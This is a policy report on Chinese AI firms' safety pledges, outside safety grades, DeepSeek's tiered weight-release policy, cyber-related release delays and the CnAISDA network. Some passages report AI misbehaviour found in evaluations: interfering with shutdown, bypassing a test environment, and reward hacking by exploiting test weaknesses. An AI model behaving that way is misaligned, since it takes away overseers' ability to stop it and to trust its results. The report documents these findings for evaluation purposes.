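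This went beyond signing a pledge, and it came only seven months after the pledge was made. But Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) described the entries as brief summaries of common practices, "relatively generic" and without detailed insight into individual companies. An outsider cannot use them to find out, for instance, what DeepSeek's baseline is or whether Tencent has ever held back a model because it failed a test.

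The rest of CAICT's report gives some idea of what companies may mean by a baseline. The report uses Alibaba's compliance rules on personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property to illustrate red lines. It uses an American document, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, to illustrate how a company should decide which frontier risks it will accept. That framework links levels of risk to decisions about deployment. If one of the 18 companies had disclosed a similar policy, CAICT would have had a good reason to cite it instead.

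CAICT also acknowledges in its report that AI safety in large companies usually belongs to one business department, which struggles to coordinate the research, legal and computing departments whose help it needs. A company could therefore have the safety team that the first AIIA commitment requires, and disclose it truthfully, even if the team had little influence over releases.

### Whether DeepSeek declined to sign the 2025 version

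At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, CAICT led the launch of the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework at a session hosted by CnAISDA. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) called it a second round of commitments and said that some key companies, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent". A reader replied below the article that this was "highly misleading". The reader said that the framework was the AIIA's plan for future work, that companies had not signed it because its tasks still lay ahead, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was keeping the original commitments.

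The documents support the reply on the main point. CAICT's announcement contains the full text but no list of signatory companies. Its opening paragraph attributes the initiative to "members" of CnAISDA, and CAICT presented it with Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and another state research institute. CAICT's January 2026 report gives the number of companies that had signed the 2024 commitments, but it mentions the 2025 framework separately and gives no signatories for it. A list that leaves out DeepSeek may exist, but neither document includes one.

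Concordia AI instead treated the framework as an update of the 2024 pledge and reported that five new signatories had joined the original 17. DeepSeek was among those 17, so on that reading it was not absent.

The reply's description of the framework as a work plan is less convincing. The text has seven commitments in much the same form as the 2024 pledge, describes itself as a code of conduct, and contains no schedule or division of tasks. CAICT did say that it would work with "signatory companies" to carry out the framework through disclosure and testing, which may be the basis for that description. CAICT's report does not name the 18 companies, so it cannot confirm that DeepSeek was one of them.

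DeepSeek's absence is therefore poor evidence that the company had turned away from safety commitments. The changes to the text are more informative. The first five commitments stayed the same, and a new seventh covers international cooperation, public education and skills training. The revised sixth calls for preventing risks "in frontier fields" and the misuse of AI in high-risk situations. Elmgren and colleagues saw marginally more emphasis on frontier risks. Concordia AI agreed, but noted that the framework does not define these risks and drops the references to agents and robots.

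The same revision removed the phrase about "uncontrollable elements", the only one in the pledge that pointed to loss of control. The new version has more on people misusing AI and less on AI that people cannot control. The drafters may simply have wanted shorter wording, and the revision came a year before TC260 described models disabling shutdown scripts in version 3.0 of its framework.

### Who met the Seoul commitments

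In October 2025, eight months after the Paris deadline, Elmgren and colleagues judged that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments (Z.AI, MiniMax and 01.AI) had fulfilled them. The judgement does not cover DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had never signed and had made no comparable commitment.

A month later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, appeared to contradict Elmgren and colleagues. Its table *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded that Z.AI had published a safety framework and was putting it into practice. But the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July, found that Z.AI had no published framework. The later finding is more credible because it rests on newer evidence and agrees with Elmgren and colleagues. The earlier entry may have come from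 Z.AI's own survey answers, since the table explicitly relies on such answers for two other companies.

One of those two was xAI, Elon Musk's American company, which the 2025 table listed as having "substantially implemented" its framework. The 2026 index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision. xAI's practices may have deteriorated in the meantime, but its case is a good reason to be cautious about any company's reports about itself.

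For the 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the risk policies and release decisions of the following months. The table gives the overall grades and two of the six category grades. "Safety frameworks" covers published rules for managing severe risks, and "current harms" includes privacy, how companies respond to incidents, and performance on safety benchmarks.

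| Company | Pledge signed | Overall | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seoul | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | Seoul | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Seoul | C | C | C |
| Meta | Seoul | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.AI | Seoul and AIIA | D- | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | AIIA | D- | D- | C- |
| xAI | Seoul | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | AIIA | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Seoul | F | F | F |

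None of the three Chinese companies had a published framework. The institute attributed their ratings largely to China's regulatory environment rather than to the companies' own leadership on safety. Reviewers called relying entirely on government guidance "complete passivity" towards the dangers of highly advanced AI. The index credited Alibaba with separate safety work in its Qwen model team and its company-wide security team, which suggests that the company had kept at least part of the first AIIA commitment. Z.AI and Alibaba also did better on current harms than Meta, xAI or Mistral, which fits the emphasis of China's filing standard.

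Western signatories also fell short. France's Mistral, which had signed in Seoul, came last overall, and two years later the institute was still urging it to publish a full safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all published frameworks but then weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. Some made a pause depend on what competitors did. The Seoul text lets companies revise their methods, but its promise to withhold a model with unacceptable risks has no exception for competition.

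These failures count against treating broken safety pledges as a mark of authoritarian rule. But weakening a published rule is different from never publishing one. The institute could identify what the four American developers had changed because their earlier promises were public. If Z.AI had an internal threshold and relaxed it, outsiders could not tell.

The index has biases that probably lower the Chinese grades somewhat, although the institute tried to compensate by giving its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation. It includes an indicator for the Seoul commitments but none for the AIIA's. Companies also earn credit for answering the institute's survey, which Alibaba and DeepSeek did not do, and for endorsing a statement supporting a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. All three indicators belong to the information-sharing category, so they cannot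 explain why Z.AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek each received an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside testing before release.

### Publication and verification

Reviewers can grade companies only on the information they can find. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, also used publicly disclosed behaviour to score 16 companies on their 2023 pledges to the American government. With this method, a careful but secretive company can score worse than a careless one that publishes impressive documents.

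The same caution applies to the most detailed count of Chinese disclosures. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that developers had published safety results that researchers could match to a specific model for only 31 of the 857. The results were available at or before launch for nine models, or 1.1% of the total. The researchers found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

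Seven of the nine developers, all but Moonshot and StepFun, had signed the AIIA commitments, directly or through a subsidiary. These figures do not prove that the seven broke the pledge, because many of the releases may predate it and companies may have tested models privately. The pledge also requires signatories to test models and inform the public of potential risks, but not to publish the test results. A general warning in a user agreement could meet the requirement to inform the public.

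The count reflects worse on open reporting, the third marker of a safety culture. Private tests can help a developer fix its own model, but they do not help users, rival developers or outside researchers recognise a danger. The safety assessments that companies file with regulators probably do not contain many of the missing frontier-risk results either, because the filing standard does not require such tests.

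CAICT is well placed to verify the AIIA commitments because it collects the disclosures and tests models. Its November 2025 tests found weak protection against misuse in open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, companies that had all promised appropriate safety measures for open-source releases. Yet two months later, CAICT's report still described verifying companies' disclosures as future work.

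Tests of finished models can show that a safeguard fails, but not whether the company found the weakness before launch, who approved the release or whether the safety team objected. An outsider would need access to staff and internal records to learn these things, and neither version of the Chinese pledge gives anyone a right to that access.

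## Developers' risk policies and delayed model releases in 2026

The AIIA pledge left each company to set its own risk limits. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a voluntary template for doing so, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which they later revised as version 2.0. DeepSeek drew on the framework for a risk policy in December 2026. Unlike the AIIA pledge, the policy commits the company not to release a model whose remaining risks it judges unacceptable. By then Z.AI and Moonshot had each changed a release because of how the model could help hackers.

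### Red lines and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Lab used the framework's red lines (intolerable risks) and yellow lines (early warnings) in its own tests. The framework's first version covered cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control.

A developer that follows the framework identifies the risks, sets thresholds, analyses the model, compares the results with the thresholds, adds precautions and assigns responsibility for these steps. The analysis covers the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat (such as a criminal, or the model itself) and the ability that would make the harm possible. A model that is acceptable on a filtered website can therefore be unacceptable as a download, and DeepSeek based its policy on that distinction.

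Concordia AI helped write the framework's red lines and also tested DeepSeek's model. If Concordia misjudged where a danger begins, its tests may repeat the mistake.

### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its internal policy on 3 December 2026. It had been much less open the year before. In September 2025, Chang and Hsiao relayed a report that the company had tested its models for frontier risks but kept the results private (*DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*).

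DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (赵, 2026), it defines loss of control broadly. The term means that people can no longer reliably guide, modify or shut down a model, and it includes deception, self-replication, self-improvement, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

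In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators have to answer three questions:

1. What is the model able to do?
2. Does it tend to use that ability?
3. Can the precautions available in a given release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level?

DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to, as 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. People who download the weights do not get the filters on DeepSeek's website and API, so evaluators must switch the filters off and test again before the company publishes any weights. Hosted services and open weights also need separate approvals, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

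DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models, which people can use only through their developers' services. It does this separately for each risk area, regardless of the model's overall ranking (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026).

| Tier in a risk area | Position of the new model | Conditions for publishing its weights |
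|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against the red lines, strict precautions, consideration of a staged release, and approval from the ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval from the ethics committee |

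DeepSeek refers to categories in version 2.0 of the framework for its red lines. The safety margin is the distance between a red line and the risk that remains after precautions. DeepSeek has set no numerical limit for this margin and relies on expert judgement. ChinaTechNews reports that the company has not committed to publishing the full analysis behind a margin, so outsiders might learn that an L3 model had passed without being able to check how narrowly.

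DeepSeek will publish more than most Chinese developers have so far. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), each model card, the document that describes a new model, must confirm that the company evaluated the model under the policy, name the risk areas, summarise the results (including any from outside testers), and give the reasons for the release. Outsiders will at least be able to check whether DeepSeek has kept this part of its promise.

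If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). These responses all concern release, whereas the Shanghai framework may also require a developer to suspend development if its model crosses a red line. Suspending development matters for loss of control because a model could cause harm inside a company before anyone outside can use it. DeepSeek promises to protect its systems against theft and unauthorised access, but those protections mainly guard against people rather than the model's own behaviour.

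刘 reports training delays at two American developers. OpenAI said on 18 November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has announced no comparable pause.

### An imagined model

Suppose DeepSeek wants to release a new model, and its evaluators can score the model's dangerous ability in each area out of 100. The real policy has no such scores, and the numbers below are invented only to show how the tiers work.

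| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 82 | 80 | 90 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 60 | 70 | 85 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 65 | 75 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 76 | 68 | 75 | L3 |

The new model averages about 68, compared with 71 for the strongest open-weight model. A company that looked only at the average would treat the new model as less dangerous than a model anyone can already download. DeepSeek grades each area separately, so it would notice that the new model matches the best closed models on loss of control.

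People download a model as a whole, so the strictest result in any risk area determines whether the weights can be released. DeepSeek would have to test the model without filters, assess its cyberattack and loss-of-control risks against the red lines, and get the committee's approval. It would also have to document a safety margin on loss of control, and without one it could not publish the weights even if the model posed no chemical risk.

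DeepSeek could still release the hosted version if its filters and monitoring reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It might also retrain the model and try again. If retraining lowered the loss-of-control score from 76 to 72, the model would fall to L2 in that area and no longer need the documented margin, but DeepSeek would still have to complete the L2 analysis and get approval.

### When rivals improve

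Now suppose that DeepSeek leaves the model unchanged while one competitor publishes an open-weight model that scores 85 on cyberattacks and another offers a closed model that scores 80 on loss of control. DeepSeek's model then drops from L2 to L1 on cyberattacks and from L3 to L2 on loss of control. It can do as much damage as before, but DeepSeek now faces fewer conditions for publishing it.

Reference models can improve quickly. Moonshot's newest model scored 81% on a hacking test on which its predecessor had scored 33%. A DeepSeek model that scored 50% would have been at L2 with the older Moonshot model as the open-weight reference, and at L1 with the newer one.

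A reasonable argument for comparing models in this way is that withholding a weaker model does little to stop criminals who can already download a stronger one, while researchers and defenders lose a useful tool. If every open-weight developer adopted the same rule, the leading developer would always face L2 conditions or stricter. In practice, a less careful competitor can release its model first and lower the requirements for every developer behind it.

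The red lines are supposed to prevent this, because they concern the harm itself and do not change when a rival's model improves. But DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis only at L2 and L3. If a rival published a model that crossed a red line, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model could count as L1 and not require the analysis. The general promise not to release a model with unacceptable risks would still apply, but fewer people would have to examine whether the risks were acceptable.

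DeepSeek's way of recording risk is a partial safeguard. According to 程, DeepSeek's evaluators must document severity, likelihood, uncertainty and its sources, marginal contribution, and cumulative contribution. Marginal contribution is presumably what one release adds to existing dangers, and it will often look small. The cumulative figure could show that small additions have added up to a large one, but DeepSeek has not set a limit for it.

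The August version of V4 Pro shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Concordia AI found that the model was behind the best open-weight models in every area. If DeepSeek used those results, the model would be L1 throughout and would not need the committee's approval, even though it interfered with shutdown in tests.

The result might be different if the tiers measured risk rather than capability, and accounts of the policy differ on which they measure. 程 describes L1 as a level of risk, while Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes it as a level of capability. In Concordia AI's comparison, V4 Pro was more willing than the other models to persuade people on harmful topics, which should count against it only if the tiers measure risk.

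### Who sits on the ethics committee

The committee oversees the whole policy and must approve the weights of any model at L2 or L3. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. The members come from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The company may also invite outside experts.

Most of these people work for the company whose release they are judging, and some built the model or will have to sell it. If each team had one vote and the majority decided, the management, model, product and operations teams could outvote the other three and approve a release.

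The minimum of seven members matches China's trial *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review* (2023), which govern ethics committees in organisations that do sensitive research. They also call for some members from outside the organisation. DeepSeek's committee could meet that condition by making its invited experts regular members, which would give the public more reason to trust its decisions.

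The IAEA's group also recommended internal safety units, so an internal committee is not in itself a bad sign. DeepSeek has ordered its evaluation teams to work independently of the teams that manage releases, which gives the evaluators some protection while they gather evidence. This independence does not help them if the committee overrules them, because no outsider has a right to see the disagreement. In early December, the policy was only days old, and the committee had not publicly blocked a model under it.

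### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Z.AI had already delayed a release, although it had no published policy of this kind. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

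A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed Z.AI was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying open weights. The delay is also a rare public example of the first marker of a safety culture, the authority to stop a project, although Z.AI had decided from the start that the delay would be short.

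Z.AI deliberately created much of the danger by training GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities through practice in controlled environments. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real vulnerabilities into working attacks.

DeepSeek's tiers would have been hard to apply to these results. If Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the closed reference models, GLM-5.3 would be at L3 on CyberGym but no higher than L2 on ExploitBench. ExploitBench is probably the better guide to what an attacker could do, because a known flaw is of little use to someone who cannot exploit it. But a company could prefer whichever test put its model in the lower tier.

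The two weeks were most useful to defenders, who could look for flaws before attackers got unrestricted copies. Z.AI also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs with a GLM model. The company said its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, including over 1,000 of high or critical severity.

The delay did less to make the weights safe. Z.AI had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is included in the weights, and users can often undo it. Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

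Moonshot chose a method that is harder to undo. On 24 October it announced that it had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%.

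Anyone who downloads a model that lacks certain knowledge has to train it back in, which is usually harder than removing a filter or a refusal. Moonshot also gave up some performance on its own service, where it could have relied on filters. Moonshot's change is therefore better evidence of concern about misuse than a delay followed by the public release of the same weights.

The cut removed only about a sixth of the model's gain over its predecessor, though. The score rose 48 points from the predecessor's 33%, and would have risen 57.5 points without the cut. People who download Kimi K3.1 Pro still get a far better hacking tool than Moonshot had offered before.

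Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, less than two weeks after the announcement. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December the model led all open-weight models on an independent index of general ability. Moonshot evidently kept its market position despite the precaution, so other developers have less reason to claim that doing the same would hurt theirs.

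### ByteDance's safety department and reward hacking at DeepSeek

Some of the year's changes took place inside companies and are harder to judge. In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had set up a new safety department. This could help with the fourth marker, resources set against production pressure, if the department has enough staff, computing power and authority. It will make little difference to frontier risk if other departments do not cooperate with it, a problem CAICT had already noted in large companies, or if most of its work is content control.

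The same issue covered DeepSeek's efforts to reduce reward hacking in agents. Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for results, such as a program that passes its tests. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task, for example by rewriting the tests so that a broken program passes. If training keeps rewarding such tricks, the model may learn to use them in other work, where nobody is checking for them.

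DeepSeek's open discussion of the problem is a good sign because it tells other developers about a fault they probably share, but it does not mean DeepSeek has solved it. Concordia AI found in its test logs that the August version of V4 Pro sometimes searched directly for answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment. Exact shortcuts were few, but Concordia AI thought the tendency deserved continued attention. DeepSeek may have improved its training since then.

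### Why the companies acted

Concern about safety is part of the explanation. Moonshot accepted a lower score on a test that it could have used in its advertising. DeepSeek paid for an evaluation that it could not change or block, and published its policy about a week after Concordia AI released the unflattering results. DeepSeek also included loss of control, which few chatbot buyers would ask about. Z.AI's record is more mixed, since it trained its model to find security flaws and then delayed releasing the weights because the model had become so good at finding them.

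The companies also had reason to expect new rules. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* that analysts warned China might restrict open releases as its models approached the cyber and biological risks of Anthropic's Mythos. A month later, Cheung and Wang (2026) described an emerging official approach in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. Developers would release basic abilities freely, submit frontier abilities to a security review, and keep the most sensitive models in China.

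DeepSeek's three tiers look much like this approach, except that the company does the reviewing. A developer that expects regulation may introduce a milder version first, hoping to influence the rules or show that they are unnecessary. Developers also had foreign governments to consider, since Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be looking for ways to regulate open-source models.

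There is less evidence that Chinese officials demanded any of these steps. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* concludes that officials did not regard the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. In July, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". He also warned about the pace of AI in the same speech, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Companies therefore could not be sure that open releases would remain unrestricted, or that officials would approve of holding one back.

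Foreign customers probably influenced DeepSeek's policy more than they influenced the other companies' decisions. The policy's title refers to "systemic risk", the term the European Union's AI Act uses for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's 2025 code of practice for these models names nearly the same four areas as DeepSeek's policy, but adds radiological and nuclear risks to the chemical and biological ones. Concordia AI, which DeepSeek hired, was one of 20 organisations that the European AI Office selected for a workshop on the qualifications of outside evaluators.

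European companies that run DeepSeek's models on their own computers have an obvious interest in such a policy. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) presented Concordia AI's results as a concern for these companies. They can show the policy to their lawyers and regulators, though ChinaTechNews expects some will still need to test the weights themselves. No customer is known to have asked for the policy, so the evidence that customers influenced it is the close match in wording and subject.

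Commercial advantage can explain both open releases and restrictions on them. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* argues that open weights can turn this shortage into an advantage, since other companies run the model on their own machines. A laboratory short of computing capacity would want to publish its weights soon, which fits the short delays at Z.AI and Moonshot.

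Restricting a model's release can also be profitable. A warning that a model is too good at hacking for immediate release advertises its abilities, and Z.AI published its warning with favourable benchmark scores and a new website listing the flaws its models had found. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) found in *Beyond DeepSeek* that Chinese developers were still looking for ways to turn the popularity of open-weight models into lasting businesses. A company that keeps its best model on its own servers can charge everyone who uses it. DeepSeek's L3 rules would let it do so while citing safety, though it says it remains committed to open weights.

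For now, the L3 rules require little sacrifice from DeepSeek, because its models are behind the best closed ones in every risk area Concordia AI tested. Its motives will be easier to judge when one of its models reaches L3. If the company withholds the weights but rushes out an equally capable hosted version with weak safeguards, commercial advantage will be the better explanation for withholding them. If it also delays or limits the hosted version and loses revenue as a result, its concern about safety will be much more credible.

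## The China AI Safety and Development Association

CnAISDA is a network of eight universities, laboratories and state research bodies, and its main work is to represent China in international discussions of AI safety. Unlike Britain's AI safety institute, it does no testing of its own. It had no known part in the release decisions of Z.AI, Moonshot and DeepSeek, although its organisers present it as China's equivalent of such an institute.

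### Why China wanted an institute

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China sent academics led by a vice minister of science and technology, and signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes there. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces CnAISDA to the summit. Drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents, it concludes that a small group of well-connected Chinese scholars saw the new institutes and wanted a counterpart.

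In November 2024 the US Commerce Department convened the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its ten initial members included the European Union, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China, which still had no such institute. Individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). Observers told DigiChina that China may have been absent because its ministries moved too slowly, because the organisers preferred like-minded partners, or because Chinese officials feared announcing an institute and then not being invited.

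By then several Chinese groups were competing to become the national AI safety institute. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when the US-based physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese institute. The next month, some observers took the Third Plenum's call for AI oversight as a sign that one was coming. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared claiming to represent a national one.

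Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was among the most active contenders. He announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. In September he showed a slide at the United Nations about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", the literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng directs, also opened in September and does similar work for the city of Beijing.

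CnAISDA made its public debut on 11 February 2025, at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, in *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), reported that the association had the Chinese government's support and would represent China in dialogue with other countries' institutes. The institute had helped organise the event, so this was the association's own account of its status. In July, Huo Fupeng, who heads an innovation centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, became the first official to publicly confirm the government's support.

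### Development first in Chinese, safety first in English

The words "research network" (研究网络) in the Chinese name describe the structure accurately. The government joined existing institutions and so avoided choosing a winner among the rival groups. The English name uses "association" instead, and Singer and colleagues suggest the organisers may have wanted to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

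The Chinese name also puts development (发展) before safety (安全), while the English name reverses them. DigiChina notes that balancing development and security is one of Xi Jinping's core messages, so a Chinese institution would naturally claim both goals. Singer and colleagues suspect that the organisers stressed safety for foreigners and development for readers at home. That is plausible, but the English name was unsettled at first. The Tsinghua institute's English headline about the Paris event also put development first. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who became the association's main public spokesperson, called it a "Network" in an English-language article.

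The English and Chinese versions of the document that CnAISDA presented in Paris differ in a more important way. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human survival. The Chinese version calls for early warnings (预警) about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. The AIIA pledge sets no thresholds either. Both versions of the Paris document support a scientific consensus on red lines.

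Both also say that the international community should be able to stop dangerous models from spreading and operating. This is a bold aim for a Chinese body, since many of the country's developers publish their models' weights. Fu defended open-source models in her article about the launch, disagreeing with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned that releasing increasingly powerful models could lead to catastrophe. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency helps people find problems.

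### Members, leaders and money

The eight members named at the launch were still the members in July 2026:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- Shanghai AI Lab
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

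The last two are part of the MIIT. CCID was a surprising choice because it had done little international work on AI. It coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the national semiconductor industry association, and part of its business serves the arms industry. Singer and colleagues thought CCID might provide administrative support, or might argue for development among members who care more about safety.

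Zeng's Beijing institute is not a member of CnAISDA, although Zeng is one of the association's listed experts. The institute has continued its own research. Graylin and colleagues report that its ForesightSafety Bench, a set of tests for AI models, extends to autonomous agents, robots and existential risks. In their view, institutions in Shanghai build much of the technical equipment for testing models, while those in Beijing work out which risks to test for.

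CnAISDA did not announce a director at its launch. Its website listed ten experts but not their roles. One is Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Another is Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the State Council. Tsinghua also provides the association's address and telephone number.

In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues found that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. The missing website suggests that little of its work was aimed at Chinese developers, though they could hear from its members directly without one.

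The association also has little legal standing. DigiChina found no clear indication that it was a government office, though some members belong to ministries and all are under state supervision. No published rule lets CnAISDA demand access to a model, delay a release or issue requirements. It can advise officials and bring experts together. Its members also test models and help write standards, but they do so under their own names and did much of this work before CnAISDA existed.

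### Britain's and America's institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, succeeded the two institutes announced at Bletchley. The figures for Britain's funding and staff come from Carnegie's June 2025 study, and those for CnAISDA come from Elmgren and colleagues' October 2025 article.

| | CnAISDA | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main role | Represent China abroad, convene experts and advise the government | Test advanced models and research their risks | Test advanced models and support standards |
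| Form | Network of eight institutions | Government body | Part of the US Commerce Department |
| Money and staff | No budget or staff of its own | £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff | Government funding |
| Access to models | None of its own | Through cooperation with companies, and to public models | Through cooperation with companies, and to public models |
| Example of a 2026 finding on a Chinese model | None under its own name | Kimi K3 bypassed its test environment | DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier |

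Like CnAISDA, the British and American institutes are not regulators and have no power over model releases. The main difference is that they employ people to test models and publish what they find. The American institute also shows how much such a body depends on politics in a democracy. Its founding director resigned soon after Donald Trump took office in 2025, and that June the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the institute's name while keeping many of its functions.

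Canada, France and India are closer comparisons because they also built their institutes from existing organisations. Singer and colleagues observed that when France and India announced theirs in January 2025, neither discussed the possibility that people would struggle to control advanced AI. CnAISDA's founding document names catastrophic and existential risks. So a network structure doesn't show that a government is avoiding the subject, though it makes it harder to tell who is responsible for any particular task.

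### Two conferences in Shanghai

CnAISDA's first major public activity after Paris was a three-hour plenary session on development and safety, which it organised more than five months later at the World AI Conference in July 2025. The session was the first at the conference to focus explicitly on safety. According to Concordia AI, the speakers included Bengio, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and several Chinese officials. The most specific result was the revised set of company pledges, an effort CAICT had led.

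On 18 July 2026, during the next conference, CnAISDA held a closed evening dialogue on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people took part, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India, Singapore, South Korea and the Netherlands. Yao named misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as three kinds of frontier risk. Other speakers presented a national assessment of AI capabilities, safety benchmarks and a model for grading how mature an organisation's safety work is. These details come from *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance.

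Despite the title, none of the talks in that account was specifically about power grids, hospitals or other infrastructure. The participants discussed whether countries could recognise each other's standards, but the account mentions no agreement. They also discussed the "positioning and role" of AI safety research institutions, a question CnAISDA had left open since its launch.

CnAISDA is not known to have tested a model jointly with any foreign institute, but some of its members have come closer. BAAI worked with Singapore on red-teaming, and Shanghai AI Lab used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, in its own evaluations. Shared software makes results easier to compare, although each side still runs its tests alone.

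American policy is partly responsible for the lack of joint work, though the Chinese government has also made cooperation difficult. In March 2025 the US government put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfers. Elmgren and colleagues explain that the listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but that its limits are unclear enough to discourage it. For example, an American scientist who wanted to run a joint test with BAAI would have to ask whether sharing the test counted as transferring technology.

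### The World AI Cooperation Organization

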